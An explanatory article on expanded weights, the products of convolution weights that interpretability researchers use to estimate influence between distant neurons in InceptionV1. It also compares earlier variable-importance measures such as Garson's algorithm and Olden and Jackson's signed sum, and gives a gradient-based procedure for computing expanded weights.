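# Expanded weights: multiplying convolution weights to estimate influence between distant neurons

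## Convolutional layers, InceptionV1 and what "influence" means

An expanded weight is an estimate of how strongly one neuron affects another several layers later in a neural network. Researchers compute it by multiplying the weights along each path between the two neurons and adding up the results, ignoring the non-linear steps or replacing them with linear ones. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) described the method for InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does from the parts inside it. Researchers who study transformers, the architecture behind language models, call the same kind of product a virtual weight.

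Weights stay the same after training, so one calculation covers every possible input. But multiplying weights leaves out the non-linear steps, which perform much of a network's computation, so a large product can accompany a small effect or none.

### Convolution, stride, ReLU and pooling

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer is a neuron, and the number it outputs for a given input is its activation. The neuron computes this number by taking a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, adding a constant (the bias) and applying a non-linear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

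Most layers in image networks are convolutions. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes a convolution as a small grid of weights, the kernel, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight in the kernel by the value underneath it and adds up the results. The network therefore applies the same few weights across the whole image, and each output depends on a small patch of it. The operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix. For a 3×3 kernel on a 4×4 image, Dumoulin and Visin give a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns, where each row contains the nine kernel weights and seven zeros.

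Images and hidden layers both consist of channels. A colour photograph has three (red, green and blue), while a hidden layer may have hundreds, each a grid of activations. The kernel has a separate grid of weights for each input channel. At each position, the convolution multiplies the values in every channel by the matching weights and adds up all the products. *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through an example with two input channels. In the first channel, the values 1, 2, 4, 5 and the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 give 37. In the second, the values 0, 1, 3, 4 and the weights 0, 1, 2, 3 give 19. The output at that position is the sum, 56.

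Interpretability researchers usually use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, as *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) does. A layer with 28×28 positions and 256 channels then has 256 neurons, each with 784 activations per image.

The weights between two convolutional layers then form an array with four dimensions: relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Pick one input channel and one output channel, and what remains is a little grid, say 5×5, with one weight for each offset between the two neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, read the signs in the obvious way: where the weight is positive, the earlier neuron excites the later one, and where it is negative, it inhibits it. In symbols, output channel *j* at position (x, y) computes

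$$z_j(x,y) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_{u,v} W[u,v,i,j]\; a_i(sx+u,\, sy+v), \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of input channel *i*, *W* is the weight array, $b_j$ is the bias and *s* is the stride.

The stride *s* is the distance the kernel moves between positions. With a stride of 2, the output grid has about half as many positions along each side. For an input of side *i*, a kernel of side *k* and a border of *p* zeros around the input, Dumoulin and Visin give the output side as ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1. InceptionV1's first layer has i = 224, k = 7, p = 3 and s = 2, so its output side is 112. A stride doesn't interfere with linear analysis, since it is equivalent to running the kernel at every position and discarding some of the outputs.

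The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so it multiplies the sum by 1 or 0, depending on the image. The bias is one of the terms added to get z, so it never appears in a product of weights, but it helps determine whether z is positive.

Max pooling shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. It has no weights, and like the ReLU it is non-linear, because the position of the largest value changes from image to image.

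### InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet. An ensemble of seven versions won that year's ImageNet classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning that the correct label was missing from the five best guesses on that share of test images. It has 22 layers with weights. Lucid, a software library for visualising networks, labels the main ones in this order:

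| Layer | Operation | Output grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 |
| maxpool0 | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56×56 | 192 |
| maxpool1 | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 28×28 | 192 |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | Inception modules | 28×28 | 256, 480 |
| maxpool4 | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 14×14 | 480 |
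| mixed4a to mixed4e | Inception modules | 14×14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
| maxpool10 | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 7×7 | 832 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | Inception modules | 7×7 | 832, 1,024 |

The network then averages each of mixed5b's 1,024 channels over the final grid, and one linear layer turns these averages into scores for the 1,000 classes. A definition file for the network hosted by MIT CSAIL also contains two normalisation steps near the input that are missing from Szegedy and colleagues' layer table, one after the first pooling and one after conv2d2. These steps rescale each activation according to the activations around it, so they are also non-linear.

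Each "mixed" layer is an Inception module, which has four parallel branches that take the same input and concatenates their output channels. In mixed3a, the first branch is a 1×1 convolution with 64 output channels. A 1×1 convolution only mixes the channels at a single position. The second branch is a 1×1 convolution down to 96 channels, followed by a 3×3 convolution up to 128. The third is a 1×1 convolution down to 16 channels, followed by a 5×5 convolution up to 32. The fourth is 3×3 max pooling, followed by a 1×1 convolution to 32 channels. The module outputs 256 channels in total.

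The 1×1 convolutions before the 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions are the bottleneck layers, which reduce computation. Mixed3a receives 192 channels, and a 5×5 convolution directly from those to 32 channels would need 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Instead, a 1×1 convolution with 3,072 weights first reduces the 192 channels to 16, and the 5×5 convolution then needs only 12,800 weights. Together they use about a tenth as many weights.

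InceptionV1 applies a ReLU after each bottleneck, so the bottleneck and the next convolution can't be combined exactly into one linear step, as two consecutive linear steps could. Szegedy and colleagues write, "All these reduction/projection layers use rectified linear activation as well," and the MIT CSAIL file has a separate ReLU after every one of them. Dive into Deep Learning makes the general point that a non-linearity after a 1×1 convolution prevents it from being folded into the next layer. Olah and colleagues still multiplied the two steps together for the weights they displayed, and noted that this ignores one ReLU.

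So even in neighbouring layers of the table, neurons are often not directly connected by weights. Of the 480 neurons in mixed3b, 288 receive their input through a bottleneck and another 64 through a max pooling step. Only the 128 in the 1×1 branch have weights that connect them directly to mixed3a. The neurons that follow a bottleneck include some of the ones people most wanted to understand. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found all 30 of mixed3b's curve-related neurons in its 96-neuron 5×5 branch.

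### What the circuits project wanted from weights

Between 2020 and 2021 the online journal Distill published Circuits, a series of articles whose contributors set out to explain each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons and the connections between them. They wanted to recover the network's algorithm by reading its weights, roughly as a programmer reads compiled code. Olah and colleagues argued that such readings can be refuted, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But a network stores weights only between adjacent layers, and their definition of a circuit also allows edges only between neurons in adjacent layers. For example, a signal from a neuron in conv2d2 to one in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b goes through max pooling, then through any of the 256 channels of mixed3a, then through the 32 channels of a bottleneck. If it takes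 the 3×3 or 5×5 branch of mixed3a, it passes through three ReLUs before it arrives. No single number in the network describes that connection, so researchers have to construct one and decide how to handle the non-linear steps.

The alternative, following the signal one layer at a time and explaining every neuron on the way, is hard because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example, neuron 55 of mixed4e, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They suspected that networks mix features this way to fit more of them into a limited number of neurons, which they called superposition. A bottleneck has very few neurons for the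 information it carries, and Voss and colleagues report that bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic. They preferred to skip these layers and look at the connection to the wider layer behind.

### Three meanings of influence

Researchers have used at least three different quantities to measure the connection between distant neurons, and people who talk about one neuron's "influence" on another don't always say which they mean.

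The simplest measure of influence is a product of weights. It is the same for every image because it depends only on the weights. Expanded weights are a measure of this kind.

A gradient is the rate at which the later neuron's activation changes when the earlier one's changes by a tiny amount, on one particular input. It depends on which gates are open on that input, so it can be large on one photograph and zero on another. Voss and colleagues mention it as an alternative when the fixed product is misleading.

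Ablation tests influence experimentally by removing the earlier neuron's activation, or replacing it with another value, then running the rest of the network again and recording what changed. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, describes this method alongside the weight-based definition from the circuits project. The study works with features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. To follow a feature forward, Bozoukov ablates the activation vector most closely related to it, finds the vector in the next layer that changes the most, and identifies the feature most similar to that second vector. In one case, two features of mixed4b, for animals facing left and animals facing right, both led to a feature of mixed4c for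 animal faces. Bozoukov doesn't report whether the weights would have picked out the same connections, so the example doesn't show how often the two approaches agree.

A very small network is enough to make all three come apart. Let neuron A feed two hidden neurons, and let those feed an output Y:

- H1 = max(0, 2A − 2)
- H2 = max(0, A − 5)
- Y = H1 − 3·H2

The path through H1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the product of weights, and the path through H2 contributes 1 × (−3) = −3. The sum is −1. Going by the product, A mildly inhibits Y, and setting A to zero should raise Y by exactly the value A had. The gradient yields a prediction of the same sort, except that it counts only the paths whose gates are open at the moment. Here are both predictions next to what really happens to Y when A goes to zero:

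| A | Y | Gradient | Change predicted from product | Change predicted from gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | +3 | −6 | −4 |
| 6 | 7 | −1 | +6 | +6 | −7 |

At A = 0.5 both gates are closed, so A has no influence, but the product still indicates one. At A = 3 only the first gate is open, and the product has the wrong sign. The gradient has the right sign but overestimates the size of the effect, because H1 reaches zero when A has fallen to 1 and lowering A further makes no difference.

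In the last row, where A = 6, every gate is open and the gradient equals the product exactly, yet both get the direction of the ablation effect wrong. As A falls from 6 to 5, Y rises to 8. Then H2 shuts off, and Y drops to zero as A falls further. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of small changes in A, but ablation is a large change.

Without the two ReLUs, Y becomes 13 − A, the gradient is −1 everywhere, and setting A to zero raises Y by A. The three measures therefore disagree only because of the ReLUs, at least in this network. In a bigger network, A may also reach Y by routes other than the ones under study, and a plain ablation measures the combined effect of all of them. To measure only the direct influence, which is the effect along the chosen paths, an experimenter has to hold everything else at its original value. The result also depends on the replacement value chosen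 for A. With the ReLUs in place, changing A from 3 to 0 lowers Y by 4, but changing it to 2, which might be its average over many images, lowers Y by only 2.

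## Multiplying weights through one hidden layer, 1991 to 2004

Multiplying weights to relate distant units is older than InceptionV1. In the 1990s and early 2000s, ecologists, hydrologists and business analysts trained small networks for tasks such as forecasting river flow or judging whether a firm should launch a product, and they wanted to know which inputs mattered most. A typical network had a handful of inputs, one hidden layer and one output, so every path from an input to the output passed through one hidden unit and had two weights. *Visualizing Weights* doesn't cite this literature, and although the arithmetic is similar, there is no evidence that one method came from the other. An advantage of the older work is that some of it tested the products on data whose true relations the researchers had chosen.

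### Garson's algorithm and the signed sum

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input *i* to hidden unit *j*, and $v_j$ is the weight from hidden unit *j* to the output. The hidden units in these networks usually applied a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Later networks have a ReLU instead.

Garson published his algorithm in *AI Expert* in 1991. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, set out the steps. Multiply the two weights on each path and take the absolute value. Divide the result by the total for all paths through the same hidden unit, which gives each input a share of that unit. Then add up each input's shares across the hidden units and rescale them to total 100%:

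$$G_i = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_j s_{kj}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{|w_{ij}\,v_j|}{\sum_k |w_{kj}\,v_j|}$$

The weight $v_j$ appears in the numerator of $s_{ij}$ and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. An input can then rank highly because it dominates a hidden unit that barely affects the output. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a biochemistry paper that uses the algorithm, prints the simplified formula, which omits the hidden-to-output weights. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give a different formula under Garson's name. They divide $|w_{ij}|\,|v_j|$ by the sum of the input weights alone, so $v_j$ still affects the result. The "Garson importance" reported in two papers may therefore be two different quantities.

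Either way, the sign is lost. Suppose an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another. The two effects should partly cancel, but as Kingston and colleagues point out, their absolute values add up and make the input look more important.

Olden and Jackson's connection weight method, from 2002, keeps the signs and skips the rescaling:

$$C_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Before them, Mak and Blanning had described a measure by Yoon and colleagues that also adds up signed products. It then converts the sums to relative contributions.

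$C_i$ is an expanded weight for a network without convolutions, and it would be exact if the hidden units were linear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that if a two-layer network has linear activations, the product of its two weight matrices gives the model's coefficients directly. Such a coefficient is the same for every example. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, distinguish it from an input's contribution on one particular example, which is the coefficient times the input's value.

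### An example with three inputs and four hidden units

Ibrahim published the weights of a small trained network in 2013, and a blogger, csiu (2017), in *Day32*, reworked the calculations from them. The network has three inputs, four hidden units and one output. These are the paths from the first input, x1:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from x1 | −0.8604 | 1.0651 | −0.1392 | 1.0666 |
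| Weight to output | −5.2075 | 2.0158 | −4.4617 | 1.5858 |
| Product | 4.481 | 2.147 | 0.621 | 1.691 |

The four products add up to 8.94. The same calculation gives 63.30 for x2 and 19.46 for x3. Most of x2's total comes from two paths, 34.46 through h1 and 23.67 through h3, and both weights on each path are large and negative.

Here are the signed sums as percentages, next to both versions of Garson's algorithm:

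| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 9.8% | 69.0% | 21.2% |
| Garson, output weights kept | 12.4% | 64.9% | 22.7% |
| Garson, output weights cancelled | 17.9% | 57.2% | 24.9% |

All three give the same order. The sizes differ because of the division by each hidden unit's total. The signs can't be the cause, since all twelve products in this network happen to be positive. The division cancels the output weights, so every hidden unit counts equally. x1 gains because its biggest shares are in h2 and h4, which have the smallest output weights.

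The sign of a single weight can change how the inputs rank. If x2's weight to h3 were +5.3051 instead of −5.3051, that path would contribute −23.67, and x2's sum would fall from 63.30 to 15.96, below x3's. Both versions of Garson's algorithm would give the same percentages as before.

### The missing slope

Mak and Blanning objected to both kinds of product in 1998. By the chain rule, a small change in an input affects the output along each path in proportion to the product of the weight into the hidden unit, the slope of the hidden unit's curve, and the weight out of it. The slope at the output is also a factor, but it is the same for every path. Garson's measure and the signed sum both leave out the hidden unit's slope. For a sigmoid unit with activation *h*, that slope is h(1 − h), which is 0.25 when h = 0.5 but about 0.01 when h = 0.99.

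That is enough to reverse the ranking of the two paths from x2 in Ibrahim's network. If h1 had an activation of 0.99 on most examples and h2 had 0.5, then x2's effect through h1 would be about 34.46 × 0.01 = 0.34, and its effect through h2 about 3.05 × 0.25 = 0.76. The path through h1 would have less than half the effect of the other, even though its weight product is about eleven times as large. The weights alone don't determine the units' activations, which also depend on the biases and the data.

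To fix this, Mak and Blanning proposed averaging each hidden unit's slope over the training examples and including the average in the product. They tried it on a network with three hidden units, trained on 36 MBA students' judgments about whether a firm should launch a new product, given seven yes-or-no facts. Their measure, Yoon's and Garson's all ranked the firm's position in its industry as the most important fact. Logistic regression, discriminant analysis and a decision-tree method all ranked expected growth in demand first. Nobody knew the true order, so the test couldn't show which set of methods was right or whether the slope correction had helped.

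### The comparisons of 2003 and 2004

The first broad comparison has the same difficulty. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, ran seven methods on one ecological dataset. The signed sum was not one of them, but they included Garson's algorithm, partial derivatives (the gradient of the output, calculated over the data), adding noise to one input at a time, and stepwise procedures that add or remove inputs one by one. They judged partial derivatives the best and the classical stepwise method the worst, according to de Oña and Garrido's summary in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (2014).

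Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, replied that field data can't establish accuracy, because the true importance of each variable is unknown. They used Monte Carlo simulation to generate data with relations they had defined, then applied the same seven methods plus the signed sum. For each method, they measured how closely the estimated ranking of the inputs matched the true one. The signed sum averaged 0.92 on this measure, and the other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Only the signed sum consistently ranked every input correctly. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

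This is good evidence that the sign matters and that a product of weights can track real importance in a small network, but it is weaker evidence for the product in general. The score compares rankings, so a method could get the order right and the sizes badly wrong. Olden had co-invented the winning method two years earlier, which is no reason to dismiss the result but makes independent tests more valuable. The outcome also depends on which relations the simulation contains. A signed sum suits an input that pushes the output in one direction throughout its range, but it can fail completely when the direction changes. For example, two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of an input *x* as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The products of the weights along the two paths are 1 and −1, so they sum to zero even though *x* entirely determines the output.

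A later software paper points to the same weakness. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) trained a network on simulated data where Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise. The derivative of Y with respect to X1 averaged about zero over the data, because X1 lowers Y when it is negative and raises it when it is positive. But the standard deviation of that derivative was about 2, so X1 was the most influential input. In a separate network that classified iris flowers, the signed sums resembled the average derivatives, while Garson's values resembled the root-mean-square derivatives, which ignore direction. If that pattern carried over to the squared relation, the signed sum would rank X1 near the bottom, and Garson's algorithm would do better, even though it lost the 2004 comparison.

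### Large sums for irrelevant inputs

Kingston and colleagues also generated a time series in which each value was 0.3 times the previous one, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus random noise. Their network received the last 15 values as inputs, 12 of which were unnecessary.

They adapted a randomisation test by Olden and Jackson to find the useful inputs. They trained the network and recorded its signed sums, then repeatedly shuffled the target values to remove any real relationship with the inputs and retrained the network. An input counted as significant if its original sum beat 95% of the sums from shuffled data. Several rounds of pruning with this test left the three correct inputs and no hidden units, with weights of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true values. Because each input then connected to the output by a single weight,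 the final network had no products of weights to test.

A network from an earlier round, with all 15 inputs and two hidden units, is more informative. Its largest signed sums were 3.50 and 3.53, for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which don't appear in the formula. The three inputs that do appear in it had sums of 0.87, −1.34 and −0.99. Yet this network predicted slightly better than the pruned one, with an error of 0.542 against 0.544, and the two networks' outputs almost coincided on a graph.

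Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned a wrong relationship, which the error measure did not reveal. They may be right, but they didn't test another explanation, that the network was fine and the sums misrepresented it. With linear hidden units, a sum of 3.5 would mean that raising the input by 1 raises the output by 3.5. If two irrelevant inputs had moved the output that much, the graphs could hardly have coincided. The large products may instead have involved a hidden unit on the flat part of its curve, where changing those inputs would have had almost no effect on the output.

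### Unstable rankings and deeper networks

Other critics found that retraining the same network changes the rankings. De Oña and Garrido used a survey of 858 bus passengers in Granada, who had scored 12 aspects of the service, such as frequency and cleanliness. They trained 50 networks, each with six hidden units, that differed only in their random starting weights. Depending on the network, the signed sums could rank nearly any aspect anywhere from least to most important. Partial derivatives were even less stable. When De Oña and Garrido averaged the results over all 50 networks, the signed sum, partial derivatives and two other methods agreed on the top three aspects: frequency, speed and information.

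Pizarroso and colleagues disagree about the derivatives. They trained 50 networks at each of three sizes on their simulated data, and found that the derivative measures hardly varied as long as the network had enough hidden units to fit well. They write that the signed sum depends heavily on the network's size and starting weights. The data probably explain part of the conflict. Passengers who like one thing about a bus tend to like the others, so different networks can reach similar predictions by relying on different answers. Some of the instability in Granada would then be correctly measured differences between networks. The manual page for the R function that computes the signed sum, NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights*, warns users not to compare values from different models.

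The same function accepts any number of hidden layers and multiplies the weights through all of them. Gedeon's 1997 measure had already covered the first two hidden layers, as *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) notes. Biomedical researchers have since used the signed sum on multi-layer networks. For example, *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* ranks genes with it, but acknowledges that no method of this kind is a gold standard.

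The tests of 2003 and 2004 offer little support for this extension. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that these measures, which researchers developed for a single hidden layer, are unlikely to work well in deeper networks. When a neuron is inactive, its outgoing weights no longer reflect its importance, and a path through many layers has many neurons that could be inactive.

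## How expanded weights are computed in InceptionV1

Olden and Jackson's signed sum is one entry in the product of two weight matrices. *Visualizing Weights* computes expanded weights by extending that product to more layers and to convolutions.

### Two matrices

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no ReLUs. Each matrix has one row for every receiving unit and one column for every sending unit:

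$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second input reaches the first output by two paths. It contributes −1 × 1 = −1 through the first hidden unit and 3 × 1 = 3 through the second. These add up to 2, the top right entry of the product.

Each additional layer adds another matrix on the left of the product, so each entry of $W_3 W_2 W_1$ is a sum over all the paths through two hidden layers. If those layers have 256 and 32 units, 8,192 paths connect each input to each output. Matrix multiplication computes this sum without listing the paths individually.

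### Two convolutions

A convolution can be written as a very large matrix in which the same few weights recur in every row. The product of two such matrices has the same repeating structure, except near the borders of the image. Two convolutions in a row with nothing non-linear between them are therefore equivalent to one convolution with a bigger kernel, and the expanded weights are that kernel.

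An example with one dimension and one channel shows where its entries come from. Let the first layer have the kernel [1, −1] and the second [1, 2]. If *a* is the input, *b* the intermediate layer and *c* the output, then

$$b(t) = a(t) - a(t+1), \qquad c(t) = b(t) + 2\,b(t+1)$$

and substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$c(t) = a(t) - a(t+1) + 2a(t+1) - 2a(t+2) = a(t) + a(t+1) - 2a(t+2)$$

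The expanded kernel is [1, 1, −2]. Its middle entry is the sum of the weight products along two paths from a(t+1) to c(t). The path through b(t) has an offset of 1 in the first layer and 0 in the second, and its product is −1 × 1 = −1. The path through b(t+1) has an offset of 0 in the first layer and 1 in the second, and its product is 1 × 2 = 2.

Real layers have many intermediate channels, and each one contributes a kernel like this. Suppose the example had a second intermediate channel, with the kernel [0, 1] in the first layer and [−1, 1] in the second. Its product is [0, −1, 1], and adding it to [1, 1, −2] gives [1, 0, −1]. The output is now the difference between the input at one position and the input two positions further along. The middle position has no net effect because the three paths with non-zero weights that start there cancel out.

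In general, the expanded weight from input channel *i* to output channel *k* at displacement *d* is

$$E[d,i,k] = \sum_j \; \sum_{u_1 + s_1 u_2 = d} W_1[u_1,i,j]\; W_2[u_2,j,k]$$

The outer sum runs over the intermediate channels *j*. The inner sum runs over every pair of offsets, $u_1$ in the first layer and $u_2$ in the second, that leads to the displacement *d*. For images, the displacement and both offsets each have a horizontal and a vertical part. The result has the same four dimensions as an ordinary weight array. For more than two layers, one applies the formula again with *E* in place of $W_1$.

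The formula includes the first layer's stride, $s_1$, because one step in the intermediate layer equals $s_1$ steps in the input. With a first-layer stride of 2, the kernels [1, −1] and [1, 2] combine without overlapping to give [1, −1, 2, −2].

### Kernel growth and parallel branches in InceptionV1

If the first kernel has side $k_1$ and the second $k_2$, the expanded kernel has side

$$K = k_1 + (k_2 - 1)\,s_1$$

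A third layer adds $(k_3 - 1)\,s_1 s_2$, and later layers follow the same pattern, so kernels grow faster after each layer with a stride above 1. Pooling steps count as layers here because they also have a window and a stride.

The connection from conv2d2 to the 5×5 branch of mixed3b is a good test of the formula. A signal on this route first goes through maxpool1, which has a 3×3 window and a stride of 2. It then takes one of the four branches of mixed3a, passes through mixed3b's 1×1 bottleneck and ends with the 5×5 convolution. The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list give these figures:

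| Branch of mixed3a | Kernel from conv2d2 to mixed3a | Kernel from conv2d2 to mixed3b | Channel paths to one mixed3b neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 3×3 | 11×11 | 2,048 |
| 3×3 | 7×7 | 15×15 | 393,216 |
| 5×5 | 11×11 | 19×19 | 16,384 |
| Pooling | 7×7 | 15×15 | 1,024 |

The last column gives the number of channel paths from one conv2d2 channel to one mixed3b neuron, ignoring position. In the 3×3 branch, for example, a path can go through any of 96 bottleneck channels, then any of 128 output channels, then any of mixed3b's 32 bottleneck channels. The four branches together have 412,672 channel paths.

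The sum over intermediate channels already includes all the parallel branches, so they need no special rule. Their kernels differ in size but share a centre, so the smaller ones can be padded with zeros on all sides until they are 19×19, and all four can then be added. One mixed3b neuron then has a 19×19 grid of expanded weights for each of conv2d2's 192 channels, or 69,312 weights in total.

### What replaces the ReLUs, the pooling and the biases

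Voss and colleagues either leave out a non-linear operation or replace it with the closest linear one. Leaving out a ReLU lets every sum through unchanged.

A researcher can't simply delete max pooling, however, because it shrinks the grid to the size the next layer takes as input. The natural substitute is average pooling with the same window and stride. This is an ordinary convolution in which each channel connects only to itself, and for a 3×3 window, each of the nine weights is 1/9.

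Raising every activation in the window by the same amount raises both the largest value and the average by that amount. In max pooling, the whole effect comes from the position with the largest value, while in average pooling each of the nine positions contributes a ninth. If every position is equally likely to hold the largest value, each position's contribution under max pooling also averages a ninth over many images.

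The average is too low for a feature that appears at a single point. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the maximum of nine of them is between one and nine times their average, and it reaches nine times when only one is active. In the route from conv2d2 to mixed3b, this error matters most for mixed3a's pooling branch. Every path goes through maxpool1, but paths in that branch also go through a second pooling step, so replacing the maximum with the average can weaken them relative to the others. Copying the weight to all nine positions without dividing by nine would instead make a uniform change look nine times too large.

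Overlapping pooling windows also affect the results. Maxpool1's windows are three positions wide but only two apart, so some positions belong to two windows. In one dimension, average pooling with these windows followed by the flat kernel [1, 1, 1] gives expanded weights of [1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1] divided by 3. A ripple like this in a map of expanded weights comes from the layout of the pooling windows, not from anything the network learned.

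The normalisation step between conv2d2 and maxpool1 also needs a linear substitute. The simplest option is to leave the step out. Multiplying every channel by the same constant is equivalent, because it changes the scale of the map but not its pattern.

Biases disappear by themselves. With biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, two linear layers compute

$$W_2(W_1 a + b_1) + b_2 = W_2 W_1\, a + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

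The part in brackets is a constant that shifts the output by the same amount for every image, so it doesn't affect how the output changes when *a* changes. Removing the ReLUs also means the biases no longer help determine which activations are set to zero.

### Computing the product with gradients

Multiplying the arrays one by one is possible but tedious. For a neuron in mixed3b's 5×5 branch, a researcher would have to find eight weight arrays, six from mixed3a and two from mixed3b, and align the branches correctly. Voss and colleagues generally take gradients instead. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients during training, works backwards from an output and multiplies by the weights of each layer on the way, which is the same multiplication that expanded weights require. The procedure has six steps:

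1. Make a copy of the network and replace each ReLU with a step that returns its input unchanged.
2. Replace each max pooling step with average pooling of the same window and stride, and remove any normalisation steps that are not linear.
3. Pick one unit in the later layer, meaning one channel at one position. Choose a position near the middle of the grid, so that the borders don't cut off the kernel.
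4. Run any image through the copy and backpropagate from that unit to the activations of the earlier layer.
5. Read off the result, an array with one number for each position and channel of the earlier layer. Crop it to the part that can differ from zero.
6. Rank the earlier layer's channels by the magnitude of their weights and look at the strongest.

The small one-dimensional example illustrates step 4. The gradient at c(0) is set to 1. The second kernel, [1, 2], passes a gradient of 1 to b(0) and 2 to b(1). The first kernel, [1, −1], then turns the 1 at b(0) into 1 at a(0) and −1 at a(1), and the 2 at b(1) into 2 at a(1) and −2 at a(2). The totals at a(0), a(1) and a(2) are 1, 1 and −2, as before.

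The gradient gives the product exactly. After steps 1 and 2, the copy is linear, so each unit in the later layer is a weighted sum of the earlier layer's activations plus a constant, and its gradient is the list of those weights. Backpropagation starts with a row vector that has a 1 for the chosen unit and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by $W_2$ and then $W_1$ gives one row of $W_2 W_1$. The only approximation comes from replacing the non-linear steps.

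Any image works in step 4, even a blank one, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. The code can therefore be checked by comparing the maps from two very different images. If they differ by more than rounding error, a non-linear step is still in place.

One backward pass computes a neuron's expanded weights to every channel and position of the earlier layer, and to every layer in between. For conv2d2, the array in step 5 has 56 × 56 × 192 = 602,112 entries, of which at most 69,312 are non-zero. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so one position per channel is enough, and the 480 channels of mixed3b take 480 backward passes.

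When two layers are far apart, the expanded kernel can be larger than the earlier layer's grid. By the growth formula, the largest kernel from conv2d2 to mixed4c is 71 positions on a side, but conv2d2's grid is only 56, so no choice of unit in step 3 can avoid the borders. Feeding the copy a larger image solves this, and its convolutions accept one without any change to their weights.

Voss and colleagues point out that gradients are practical because they can be used without knowing how the software stores the weights. In TensorFlow, for example, the variable objects that hold the weights can be hard to identify in an unfamiliar model. The gradient calculation needs only the activations of the two layers, and the software keeps track of everything between them.

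In networks with batch normalisation, backpropagation also automatically includes the fixed factor by which each channel is rescaled after training. The stored convolution weights don't include this factor, so multiplying them alone would give the wrong product.

### Ranking the channels

Step 6 requires a single number for each channel's grid of weights. The square root of the sum of squares is a better choice than the plain sum, in which positive and negative weights cancel. For example, the kernel [1, 0, −1] sums to zero even though it responds strongly wherever the input changes from left to right, but the square root of its sum of squares is about 1.41. The plain sum is useful for calculating the effect of raising the channel by 1 at every position at once.

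Expanded weights don't account for how active a channel usually is. A channel with a weight of 0.5 and a typical activation of 10 contributes 5 to the later neuron, while one with a weight of 2 and a typical activation of 0.1 contributes only 0.2, so ranking them by weight gives the wrong order. The scale of a channel is also partly arbitrary in a ReLU network. Doubling all the weights into a mixed3a neuron, doubling its bias and halving all the weights out of it would leave the network's classifications unchanged, but would halve every expanded weight from that neuron. Multiplying each weight by the channel's average activation would remove this dependence, but it requires a set of images to measure the average.

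Voss and colleagues chose which weights to examine mostly by size. This usually leaves out a long tail of small weights, too many to inspect, and they say they don't know how much of the explanation lies there. They suspect it could be a lot, because polysemantic neurons may have some of their meanings in the tail.

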